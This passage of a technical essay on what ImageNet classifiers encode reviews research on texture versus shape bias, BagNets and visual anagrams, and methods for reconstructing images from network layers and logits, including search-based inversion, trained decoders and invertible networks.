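The search stops if it includes a penalty. One pair of logits that gives the right log-odds is $z_B=x$ and $z_A=-x$. Maximising $x-\lambda x^2$ then gives $x=1/(2\lambda)$, so $\lambda=0.5$ produces 1, the most typical B, and $\lambda=0.1$ produces 5. The correct $\lambda$ depends on how widely the data are spread, which can't be determined from the classifier. The same classifier is also perfect for two normal distributions with means −5 and +5 and variance 5, where the log-odds are again $2x$ but the most typical B is 5.

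Confidence in B doesn't always keep rising with $x$. If A has variance 4 instead of 1, very large values of $x$ are more likely to come from A, and the probability of B peaks at about 1.67. Even then, the value of $x$ most confidently classified as B lies further from A than the average B does, much as a caricature exaggerates what distinguishes a face.

The algebra also assumes that the classifier is right everywhere. A real network trained on a thousand B's would probably have had no examples beyond 5, so its answers there would be guesses. Mahendran and Vedaldi raised this problem about images unlike photographs.

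### A property that the categories share

Now give every example a second number, $u$, that has the same distribution in both categories and is unrelated to $x$ within each of them. The log-odds become

$$\log\frac{p(x|B)\,p(u)}{p(x|A)\,p(u)}=2x$$

and $u$ has dropped out. It might be that every real example has a $u$ between 6.99 and 7.01, so that an example with $u=-400$ would be absurd. The perfect classifier still gives the same answer for both, and a search that maximises its output has no reason to move $u$ from wherever it started.

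Having four legs is like $u$ for a network that only has to separate two breeds of dog. If we add snakes to the categories, legs become informative, but detecting any legs is enough to rule out a snake, so the number four still doesn't matter.

The condition that $u$ is unrelated to $x$ matters. Suppose $x$ and $u$ are each either +1 or −1, equally often in both categories, but they always match in A and never match in B. Neither number alone gives any information about the category, but together they determine it. The layout of an object's parts can work the same way, so a classifier would have to learn layout to separate categories that differ only in layout. How much layout an ImageNet classifier contains therefore depends on how much it helps separate ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which has to be found by experiment rather than from the algebra.

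### How far a classifier gets without layout

One way to find out is to build a classifier that can't use layout and see how well it does. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, did this with a network they called BagNet. It is a ResNet50 with most of the 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters, so each unit before the final scores takes input from at most a small square of the photograph, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The network computes 2,048 features from each square and uses them to score every category. It then averages each category's scores over all the squares and applies softmax, so the position of a square doesn't affect the result.

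With squares 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of a photograph, the network ranked the correct label among its five highest-scoring categories for 87.6% of test photographs. With squares 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. The ordinary ResNet50 in Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reached 92.9%.

BagNet is a working version of the toy dumbbell classifier. Brendel and Bethge note that for such a model, five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle, because the model ignores whether there is also a frame and a saddle. They also looked for the squares that scored highest for each category. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. The arms in Google's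 dumbbell images are a similar case.

BagNets show that a network can recognise most ImageNet categories with no information about layout, but ordinary networks might still use layout. In one of several tests of this, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis program that kept the statistics of local features but not their positions. VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. The drop is small partly because the program preserves statistics of a network's own features. The program also doesn't work for ResNets, for reasons not fully understood at the time.

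In a more informative test, the researchers masked several separate parts of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effect of masking them together is exactly the sum of the separate effects if the parts are far enough apart. VGG16 came close to this for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from it, which suggests that they combine distant parts in ways that a BagNet cannot. BagNets are therefore a good comparison for VGG16 but a worse one for more accurate networks.

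### Elephant skin on a cat

The best-known experiment in this area, by Geirhos and colleagues, concerns shape and texture. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 everyday categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. They used style transfer, which repaints one image in the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons, and four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

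Many answers matched neither category, and the researchers excluded them. Among the rest, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% of AlexNet's, 31.2% of GoogLeNet's, 22.1% of ResNet50's and 17.2% of VGG16's. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these networks are strongly biased towards texture.

Their definition of texture is broader than the everyday one. For some manufactured objects, the texture picture shows many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles, so a network that answers "bottle" may be responding to the outlines of small bottles. Both the networks and the people recognised nearly all the texture pictures before they were mixed. These classifiers therefore accept a picture of many bottles as "bottle", which is relevant to activation maximisation because it also tends to fill the frame with copies.

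Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label, and trained a new ResNet50 on the result. The share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. BagNets using 9-pixel squares had the right label in their top five for 70.0% of the original photographs but only 10.0% of the repainted ones, even after training on repainted photographs. The same network design can therefore learn to rely on shape when texture doesn't predict the label, but classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs evidently requires much less reliance on shape.

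### The dispute over texture

Whether these networks prefer texture is now in doubt. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the experiment. Style transfer carries over colours and some of the outline as well as the texture. It also spreads the texture across the background, whereas the shape appears only once, which favours texture in any network that adds up local evidence. And the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

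Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, instead of setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt the overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

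| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet50 lost far more from the 6 by 6 shuffle than from smoothing, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. But the shuffle was the stronger treatment. By their own measures, it left about 18% of a photograph's shape information, while the smoothing left about 52% of its texture. A network that depended equally on both would also have lost more from the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also adds false edges between the tiles. Their objections to the older experiment are stronger than their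 evidence for the new conclusion.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the mixed images. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, on average they named the shape category 4% of the time, the texture category 21% of the time, and neither about three quarters of the time. A ratio calculated from the remaining answers is a poor measure of how well a network uses either cue, because a network that recognised 8% of shapes and 2% of textures would get the same ratio as one that recognised 80% and 20%. People also often disagreed about the textures.

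Kim and colleagues made a replacement for the older images from 6,000 source images, with separate pictures for shape alone and texture alone, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label among all the labels. ResNet50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images. However, the researchers chose categories whose shape or texture was easy to recognise, such as clock and hourglass for the shape pictures, and strawberry and brain coral for the texture pictures. The result shows that ResNet50 can use both cues where each is distinctive, but not which one it would follow for a cat, which has both.

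Much of this dispute matters little for drawing, because a network can recognise an elephant by its skin or by the outline of its ear without encoding where the ear is. The first column of Burgert and colleagues' table is the most relevant here. It shows that the basic ResNet50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle moved the large parts of each object around.

The people in the same column kept 96.5%. They knew where an elephant's legs go, and they still recognised the elephant when its legs were in the wrong place. Good performance on scrambled photographs shows that a viewer can recognise the category without using the layout, but the viewer may still know the layout well.

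### The same pieces arranged as a wolf or an elephant

A better test of layout uses pairs of images made from the same pieces, so that only the arrangement can distinguish them. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scored a point only if it classified both arrangements correctly, which random guessing among the nine categories would achieve a little over 1% of the time.

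The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. These low scores suggest that the test measures sensitivity to layout rather than to the new patterns created where the edges of rearranged tiles meet. ResNet50 scored 16.7%, and the best of 86 networks approached human performance.

The most informative comparison is between two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. One was trained on category labels and the other, SigLIP, was trained to match images with text. They were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%, but the first scored 23.6% on the anagrams and SigLIP scored 77.8%. So two networks can label ImageNet images about equally well while differing greatly in how they use layout, as the algebra allows.

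The images are paintings on grey backgrounds, so a network that had seen mostly photographs might score low because of the style. The scoring is also strict. If a network's two answers were independent, it would need to get about 41% of the individual images right to score 16.7%, while guessing would score only 11%. So ResNet50 is at least somewhat sensitive to arrangement.

Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations. In ResNet50, the representations of two images made from the same tiles remained more alike than those of two images of the same animal, up to the last layer. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, another network trained with text, images of the same animal were more alike. Style alone is therefore less likely to explain the difference, since all the images in the comparison share a style.

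Geirhos and colleagues had greatly increased the share of shape answers by training on repainted photographs, but this kind of training had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can therefore become much less dependent on texture without becoming much better at using the arrangement of large parts. The anagram score is probably more relevant than the share of shape answers to why an optimised ostrich has several heads, although Doshi and colleagues didn't optimise any images to test this.

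### What the argument doesn't rule out

The algebra shows that labels don't require a network to learn which images are probable, but a network may still learn this. A unit that responds to a whole beetle may work well for telling beetles from spiders, even if a unit that responds to one wing case would have been enough, and the loss doesn't penalise the extra detail.

Fleuret takes pictures optimised from VGG16 as evidence that such extra information exists. They contain recognisable large-scale structures, and he credits the network with "strong generative capabilities" despite its discriminative training. He also finds the familiar miscounted and misplaced parts, which is roughly what one would expect if the network had learned more than the labels require but training had put no particular pressure on it to get the arrangement right.

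The training photographs also influence what a network learns in a way the algebra leaves out. With unlimited weights and data, a classifier could be right about every image, regardless of how common each one was. A real network has limited weights, and training adjusts them to suit the photographs that appear most often. Its features therefore reflect, to some extent, what is common in photographs, although no one can read $p(x)$ directly from them.

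How much remains open depends on the set of categories as well. Suppose the set included a category of pure static, with a known distribution $p(x|\text{static})$. Rearranging the earlier formula for two categories gives

$$p(x|\text{dumbbell})=p(x|\text{static})\cdot\frac{p(\text{dumbbell}|x)}{p(\text{static}|x)}\cdot\frac{p(\text{static})}{p(\text{dumbbell})}$$

Everything on the right is now known, so a perfect classifier with this one extra category would determine exactly how probable every image of a dumbbell is. A trained network would fall far short of that. It could separate photographs from static almost perfectly by checking whether neighbouring pixels have similar colours, and learning how the two ends of a dumbbell fit together would then barely reduce the loss.

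## How much of an image can be recovered from each layer?

Learning to predict labels doesn't require a network to preserve a fish's exact colour or position in a photograph unless these details help distinguish categories. A network may preserve them anyway, and feature inversion can test whether it does. Researchers can search for an image with the same representation as a photograph, or train a second network to turn representations into images. On AlexNet, the two methods led to different conclusions about colour, so interpreting the results requires knowing exactly what each method computes.

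### Searching for an image that matches

Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for the image $x$ that minimises

$$\frac{\|\Phi(\sigma x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}+\lambda_\alpha\sum_i|x_i|^\alpha+\lambda_V\sum_{i,j}\left((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

The first term measures the mismatch with the stored representation $\Phi_0$. Dividing by $\|\Phi_0\|^2$ puts all layers on one scale, where a perfect match gives 0 and an image whose representation is all zeros gives 1. The constant $\sigma$ is the typical overall size of a photograph's pixel values. It lets the search work with small numbers while the network still receives an image in its normal range.

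The other two terms are the image prior. The second adds up the sixth powers ($\alpha=6$) of each pixel's difference from the average photograph. This penalty is almost zero for ordinary colours but rises steeply, since doubling a pixel's difference multiplies its penalty by 64.

The third term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and with $\beta=1$ it is total variation. In networks with pooling, the search could match the target representation using isolated bright spikes, because total variation only slightly penalises a sharp change around a very small area. Setting $\beta=2$ removes the spikes, but squaring the differences favours blur, so the pictures look washed out.

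Each step of the search follows a running average of recent gradients, which smooths the path. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search for each of the 20 processing stages in a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 ImageNet photographs that the network had not been trained on.

Inverting the first few steps of the network recovered the photograph almost intact. All five convolutional layers gave recognisable, photograph-like pictures that grew fuzzier with depth. The sixth and seventh layers, which have 4,096 units each, gave pictures whose parts were arranged in a similar but not identical way to the original. For a photograph of a flamingo, the pictures recovered from the seventh layer and the logits showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. An abstract pattern that belonged to none of the 1,000 categories also left recognisable traces in every layer.

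The measured errors compare representations, not pixels, so they need not agree with how these pictures look. An error of 100% would be the average distance between the representations of two test photographs. With the same weak smoothing throughout, the error was 10.0% at the first convolutional layer, 12.6% at the fifth and 5.3% at the logits. The low error at the logits means that it is easy to find an image that produces nearly the right 1,000 numbers, and such an image may not look like the photograph. When the smoothing was very weak, the search matched the late layers accurately with images that hardly resembled anything natural.

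The pictures from late layers depend a good deal on the prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose its strength partly by eye, and from the fifth convolutional layer onwards they used a hundred times as much smoothing as in the first layers. This makes it hard to tell how much of the increasing blur in later layers comes from the network.

### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder network for each layer of AlexNet. They kept AlexNet's weights fixed, ran the ImageNet training photographs through it, and trained each decoder on pairs of a representation and the photograph that produced it. The decoder for the logits has three fully connected layers, followed by five layers that each double the picture's width and height, from 4 by 4 positions to 128 by 128 pixels. Training took 15 to 60 passes through the photographs. Once trained, the decoder took about 5 milliseconds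 per picture, while the search took about 6 seconds.

Training minimised the squared difference between the decoder's picture and the photograph:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-f(\phi)\|^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the representation and $f$ is the decoder. This choice explains why the pictures blur. Take one representation $\phi_0$, and let $m$ be the average of all the natural images that produce it, with common images counting for more. For any picture $a$ that the decoder might return,

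$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x-a\|^2\mid\phi_0\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\|x-m\|^2\mid\phi_0\right]+\|m-a\|^2$$

The decoder does not affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if $a=m$. The best possible decoder therefore returns the average pre-image.

Suppose two equally common photographs give the same representation, one of a dog facing left and one of the same dog facing right. A certain pixel is white (1) in one and black (0) in the other. If the decoder outputs 0.5 for that pixel, its squared error is always 0.25. If it outputs 1, its squared error is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which averages 0.5. The decoder therefore has a lower average error when it outputs a blend of the two photographs than when it outputs either one.

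Blur in such a picture shows which details the decoder couldn't infer from the representation. But the blurred picture is usually not a pre-image itself, so the network would probably not respond to it as it does to an image of a dog.

### Colour and position in AlexNet's last layers

The decoders produced pictures very close to the originals from the convolutional layers, with less fine detail at each successive layer. The error roughly doubled between the fifth layer and the sixth, where the network stops keeping a separate set of numbers for each position. The pictures from the logits were blurry but still had the right colours and large objects in roughly the right places. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had produced sharper pictures from these late layers but lost colour and position.

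The results probably disagree because the search stops once the match is good enough. If colour affects the logits only slightly, an image with the wrong colours can still match them well, and nothing in the prior favours the right ones. A decoder is trained on more than a million pairs of images and logits, so it can learn to infer colour from small differences in the logits. Its pictures are therefore better evidence of whether the logits contain colour information.

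A decoder trained to reconstruct images also learns which colours are common, so green grass in a reconstruction does not prove that AlexNet kept the colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained other decoders on HOG, a hand-designed description of an image that records the directions of its edges. They computed HOG from greyscale photographs, so it contained no colour, but the decoders still often coloured the sky, sea and grass correctly.

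In a harder test, they changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make a green apple and a blue one. The decoder recovered the colour from the logits each time. It could not have learned to expect blue apples, so the colour must have come through the classifier.

Dosovitskiy and Brox next altered the apple image's logits before decoding them, setting either the five largest or the other 995 to zero. The decoded picture depended mostly on the 995 smaller logits. They connected this with "dark knowledge", Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues' term for the information in the small probabilities that a classifier gives to wrong answers. For instance, a red apple and a green apple may both get the label "Granny Smith", but the red one may score higher for "pomegranate" and the green one for "tennis ball".

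The comparison is a little unfair, because 995 numbers can hold much more information than five, and the decoder was not trained on logits with some values set to zero. Still, the experiment shows that the network's five highest scores contribute little to the picture, so a good reconstruction of an apple does not come mainly from the "apple" score.

Softmax removes any amount that all the logits have in common, so the logits contain one number that the probabilities do not. Dosovitskiy and Brox are therefore not quite right to describe the two as equivalent here. Later work, described below, found that this extra number is related to brightness and contrast.

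In the sixth and seventh layers, they replaced every non-zero activation with the same fixed value. This hardly changed the pictures, especially those from the sixth layer, so nearly all the information the decoder used there must lie in which of the 4,096 units are active, a pattern that would fit into 512 bytes. Setting a random half of the activations to zero did more damage, even though AlexNet was trained with dropout, which does the same thing. Removing the weakest half and then setting the rest to the same value did little harm. The strength of an activation may therefore matter mainly as a sign of how important that unit is.

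### Does training discard the detail, or does the network's shape?

Detail could be missing from late layers because the classifier learned to ignore it or because the network's design can't preserve it. To check, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's to reconstruct images. The decoder could then reconstruct the photograph almost perfectly from the fifth layer. Its reconstructions from the fully connected layers were still blurred, but much less than before. AlexNet's design can therefore preserve far more of the image than it does when trained on labels.

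Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, object that reconstructing a whole image mixes up the effects of all the layers in between, along with the decoder's assumptions about natural images. They measured one layer at a time, in AlexNet and eight other ImageNet classifiers. They took a small patch of the layer's input, computed the layer's output at that spot, and fitted a linear decoder to recover the patch. Their score is

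$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always answering with the average patch.

In seven of the nine networks, including AlexNet, the score fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last, excluding layers whose filters cover a single position. Spiridonov and colleagues found a better predictor than depth. They counted the independent directions that account for 98% of the variation in a layer's input and divided this by the number of output channels. If the ratio was below 1, the score was close to 1 at any depth. Layers with many directions and few channels lost much of their input. In ResNet50, which alternates narrow and wide layers, depth alone predicted little.

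They also compared trained weights with random ones. The difference varied between architectures, so training on labels does not by itself explain the losses. Weights trained to reconstruct the patches scored higher than both in nearly every layer, which agrees with the AlexNet result. A layer's width limits how much can get through, and classification training leaves part of that capacity unused. These scores are lower bounds, because wider, non-linear decoders recovered more from the narrow layers. The scores also count every part of a layer's input in proportion to how much it varies, whether or not it visibly contributes to the image.

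### Many pre-images instead of an average

An average picture conceals which images went into it. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, replaced it with a model of the whole range of images that fit a representation $h$. Their decoder, a version of PixelCNN++, generates an image one value at a time, and each choice depends on the representation and on the values already chosen:

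$$p(x|h)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1},h)$$

Training raises the probability that the decoder assigns to the true image, given its representation. Sampling repeatedly from the decoder with one representation then gives many different images, and the features they share are the ones the representation determines. The squared-error decoder is a special case in which the distribution must be a Gaussian centered on one image, with a fixed variance that is equal in every direction.

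Nash and colleagues demonstrated the benefit with handwritten digits that had been randomly shifted, rotated and stretched on a canvas of 40 by 40 pixels. Before its third layer, one classifier kept only the largest activation of each channel across the whole canvas, which discarded the digit's location. Squared-error reconstructions from the third layer were blurs. The samples were sharp digits in different places, all with the style and orientation of the original. They showed, as the blurs could not, that the layer had lost the digit's position but kept the rest.

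The network with this step lost an estimated 4.5 nats more information than a similar network without it. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 4.5 nats is enough to pick one of about 90 equally likely positions ($e^{4.5}\approx 90$), a plausible amount for the location of a digit. The network that discarded this information was slightly more accurate, at 98.9% against 98.7%.

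The main experiment used three small classifiers, each with two convolutional layers, a third layer of 256 units, and logits. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). Samples from the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Those from the second varied in fine detail. Samples from the third layer varied much more on CIFAR-10, but still shared colours, textures and the general structure of the object. On MNIST, even the ten logits preserved the slant and style of the handwriting.

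Nash and colleagues then checked whether the samples were pre-images by feeding them back into the classifier and measuring how far their representations lay from the target. For comparison, they found the training image whose representation was closest to the target. The table gives the average distances for 500 test images at the third layer. Lower distances are better.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
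|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training image | 0.122 | 0.292 | 0.528 |
| One random sample | 0.135 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| Closest of ten samples | 0.095 | 0.250 | 0.579 |

In the first two layers, a single sample came closer than the nearest training image on all three datasets. In the third layer it didn't, though this is a high standard because the nearest training image is the best of tens of thousands. The closest of ten samples beat the training image on MNIST and SVHN but not on CIFAR-10. The variety among the CIFAR-10 samples therefore probably exaggerates how much information the third layer discards, since some of that variety comes from the decoder's mistakes.

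The same model gives a lower bound on how much information a layer keeps. By this measure, the biggest loss by far came between the first and second layers, although the samples only began to look very different in later layers. Nash and colleagues suggest that fine pixel detail contains more information than people suppose, so a layer can lose most of the information in a photograph with little noticeable change.

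### Photographs from 1,000 logits

A classifier that did nothing but name the category could discard everything else before its logits. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, tested how far real ImageNet classifiers are from this. They decoded the logits with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator receives the logits $z$ and 120 random numbers, and returns an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The discriminator gives an image $x$ the score

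$$D(x,z)=(w_1+W_2z)^\top\Psi(x)$$

where $\Psi(x)$ is a list of features that it computes from the image. The weights $w_1$ reward features of natural images, and $W_2z$ rewards features that suit these particular logits. An image must satisfy both to get a high score. Unlike squared error, this gives the generator no reason to average, so its pictures are sharp.

The pictures from an ordinary ResNet-152 resembled the photographs in colour, texture and background. But left and right were often swapped, positions shifted, and the number of objects, such as hockey players or dogs, changed. Teterwak and colleagues point out that the classifiers had trained on randomly mirrored and shifted photographs, which would teach them to ignore both changes. This doesn't explain the changes in number. The logits may not contain the number of objects, or the generator may be bad at reproducing it.

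Photographs that the classifier had labelled wrongly could be reconstructed about as accurately as those it had labelled correctly. The researchers concluded that these errors came from where the network drew the boundary between categories, not from a distorted representation of the image.

They also compared the ordinary ResNet-152 with a robust one, trained to keep its answers the same when an image is changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. Four people each saw 64 pairs of reconstructions and chose the one closer to the original. They chose the robust network's reconstruction 76.5% of the time. Between the ordinary ResNet-152 and Inception-V3, another ordinary classifier, they were almost evenly split, choosing ResNet-152 52.7% of the time. LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual difference on which lower is better, ranked the networks in the same order, with 0.314 for the robust network,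 0.376 for the ordinary ResNet-152 and 0.388 for Inception-V3.

LPIPS was less reliable for comparing decoders. It gave a slightly better score to an improved decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox published in 2016 than to the new one, while the four people preferred the new one 87.5% of the time. The older decoder had been trained on a very similar measure, which probably gave it an advantage.

Searches through robust classifiers had already produced better pictures, but perhaps only because those classifiers' gradients are easier to follow. The new decoder doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so Teterwak and colleagues took their result as evidence that robust logits contain more visual information. The result is good evidence against the gradient explanation, but it doesn't quite show that robust logits contain more information, because they might hold the same information in a form that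 is easier to decode.

All these reconstructions are approximate. The researchers fed reconstructions of 500 photographs back into the classifiers. When the ordinary ResNet-152 had labelled the photograph correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same label only 49.3% of the time, and the robust network did so 54% of the time. About half of the reconstructions are therefore not pre-images even in the loose sense of getting the same label as the original, however much they look like it.

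Teterwak and colleagues also added the same constant to all 1,000 logits, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. But the pictures decoded from the robust network's logits changed in contrast and sharpness, and in one picture three hockey players merged into one. When the researchers brightened photographs, the robust network's logits tended to decrease together. So the average level of this network's logits contains some information about lighting, even though it has no effect on the probabilities.

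### Decoders for newer networks

Decoders have improved a great deal since then. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used a diffusion model that could already make realistic images from text. They left its weights fixed and trained an add-on network that steers it with a classifier's last feature map. They inverted three ImageNet classifiers: ResNet50, ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional network) and SwinV2 (a vision transformer).

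In ResNet50 this feature map has 2,048 channels at 7 by 7 positions, or 100,352 numbers, two thirds as many as in the photograph. The classifier averages each channel over the 49 positions and computes its logits from the resulting 2,048 numbers. Neukirch and colleagues decoded both the full map and the averages for ten photographs from each of the 1,000 categories. They measured the similarity between the original feature map and the reconstruction's on a scale where 1 means the same direction, and counted how often the classifier's top label stayed the same. The last column shows a baseline in which the diffusion model received only the category name and the classifier labeled the resulting image.

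| Classifier | Similarity, full map | Same label, full map | Same label, averaged map | Correct label, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 23% | 72% |

Averaging over positions badly damages the reconstructions, so much of what the decoder can use depends on where in the map each activation occurs. In the baseline, a diffusion model given only the word "toucan" produces images that get the expected label from ResNet50 about as often as images made from its whole feature map, though the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Matching labels are therefore weak evidence that anything specific to the photograph has been recovered. The similarity scores and the pictures themselves are better evidence. ConvNeXt and SwinV2 gave pictures close to the originals in layout, colour and fine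 detail, while ResNet50's usually had the right layout but much less accurate colour and texture.

Neukirch and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the networks' representations. A second ResNet50, trained differently, reached a similarity of 0.50, which suggests that training accounts for part of the gap. Image size may also matter, since the networks' input photographs ranged from 224 to 384 pixels wide.

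The best-known recent decoders are for networks that are not classifiers. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for three such networks: DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; SigLIP2, which learned to match images with text; and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images. They wanted to build better image generators, not to study what the networks know. The reconstructions scored better than those from a standard network designed to compress images, although many researchers had assumed that representations like these keep the meaning of an image and lose its details.

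The score was FID, which measures how much the overall statistics of a set of reconstructions differ from those of real photographs, so lower is better. MAE got 0.16, DINOv2 0.49, SigLIP2 0.53 and the compression network 0.62. The result is less surprising given that DINOv2 turns an image into 256 lists of 768 numbers, as many numbers as there are in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, so it doesn't have to discard anything. FID also doesn't check each reconstruction against its own original, so a decoder could score well even if it got details wrong, provided that they looked realistic.

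*Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a grey Christmas hat that Zheng and colleagues' decoder, working from the last layer of DINOv2, reconstructed as red. Shi, Yang and colleagues trained their own decoder on an early layer of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2; neither model is a classifier. Their decoder kept the hat grey, even though they had first compressed the layer's output to 32,768 numbers. Over many photographs, its typical pixel error was about 3% of the full brightness range, compared with about 12% for the older decoder. This fits the pattern in AlexNet, where early layers keep detail that late ones lose, but the two systems differ in their encoders and decoders as well as in the layer used.

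The red hat example also leaves unclear whether the last layer had lost the colour or the decoder had failed to use it. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, tested a similar case in a ResNet50 classifier. The indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak are both blue birds, but the grosbeak has a chestnut patch on its wing. This patch gradually faded in pictures reconstructed from successive blocks of the network. They then trained small classifiers to identify bird species, either from the features of the last block or from the pictures reconstructed from those features. The classifiers told the two species apart 93.3% of the time from the features and 82.5% of the time from the pictures. With 30 test photographs per species, the gap is only six or seven photographs, but it suggests that the features still contained differences between the species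 that the reconstructions had lost.

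## Does a recovered image show what the network knows about its category?

Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered a blue apple from AlexNet's logits, which showed that the logits contained the colour of that particular apple. Since apples aren't blue, the recovered image showed nothing about apples in general. A recovered picture of a red apple is no better evidence, although it is easier to mistake for a sign that the network knows what colour apples are.

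### Present, used, or true of the category

At a minimum, a reconstruction can show that information is present in the network's representation. For colour, this means that the representation of a blue apple differs from that of a red one in a way that a decoder can detect. It does not show whether the classifier uses colour to choose its answer. Testing that requires changing the apple's colour and checking whether the answer changes. Reconstructing a single photograph also cannot establish that the network has learned that Granny Smiths are green, because that is a fact about the category and has to hold for apples the network has never seen.

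A network can contain information that does not affect its answer, such as the traces of lighting that Teterwak and colleagues found in the average of their robust network's logits.

Most of what a decoder has to get right also has little to do with the category. Naming one of 1,000 equally common categories takes about 10 bits, because $2^{10}=1024$. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits. Compression would reduce this a great deal, but not to anywhere near 10 bits. A JPEG file of a dumbbell photograph allows an almost perfect reconstruction of the photograph but contains no knowledge of dumbbells.

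When Teterwak and colleagues reconstructed photographs that a network had misclassified, most of the results did not look like the wrong category. They should have if a reconstruction showed what the network took the object to be. An exception was a photograph of a fire engine to which the researchers had made small, deliberately misleading changes. The ordinary network's reconstruction had a different colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine, while such changes had little effect on the robust network's reconstructions.

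### A classifier that loses nothing

Many researchers believed that classifiers succeed by gradually discarding whatever doesn't matter for the label. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a classifier that discards nothing until its very last step. They split the numbers at each stage into two halves, $x_j$ and $\tilde x_j$, and computed the next pair like this:

$$x_{j+1}=\tilde x_j,\qquad \tilde x_{j+1}=x_j+F(\tilde x_j)$$

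Here $F$ is a short series of convolutions and rectifications. To go backwards, one computes

$$\tilde x_j=x_{j+1},\qquad x_j=\tilde x_{j+1}-F(x_{j+1})$$

Suppose the halves are the single numbers 3 and 5, and $F$ squares its input. The next pair is 5 and $3+25=28$. Since the 5 is still there, we can recover the 3 by squaring 5 again and subtracting the result from 28. Squaring can't be undone, because 5 and −5 both give 25, but reversing the network doesn't require undoing it.

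Pooling would still lose information, so the i-RevNet instead moves each 2 by 2 block of positions into four channels, which halves the width and height of the map but keeps every value. The network averages each channel over all positions only at the end, then computes 1,000 logits from the averages.

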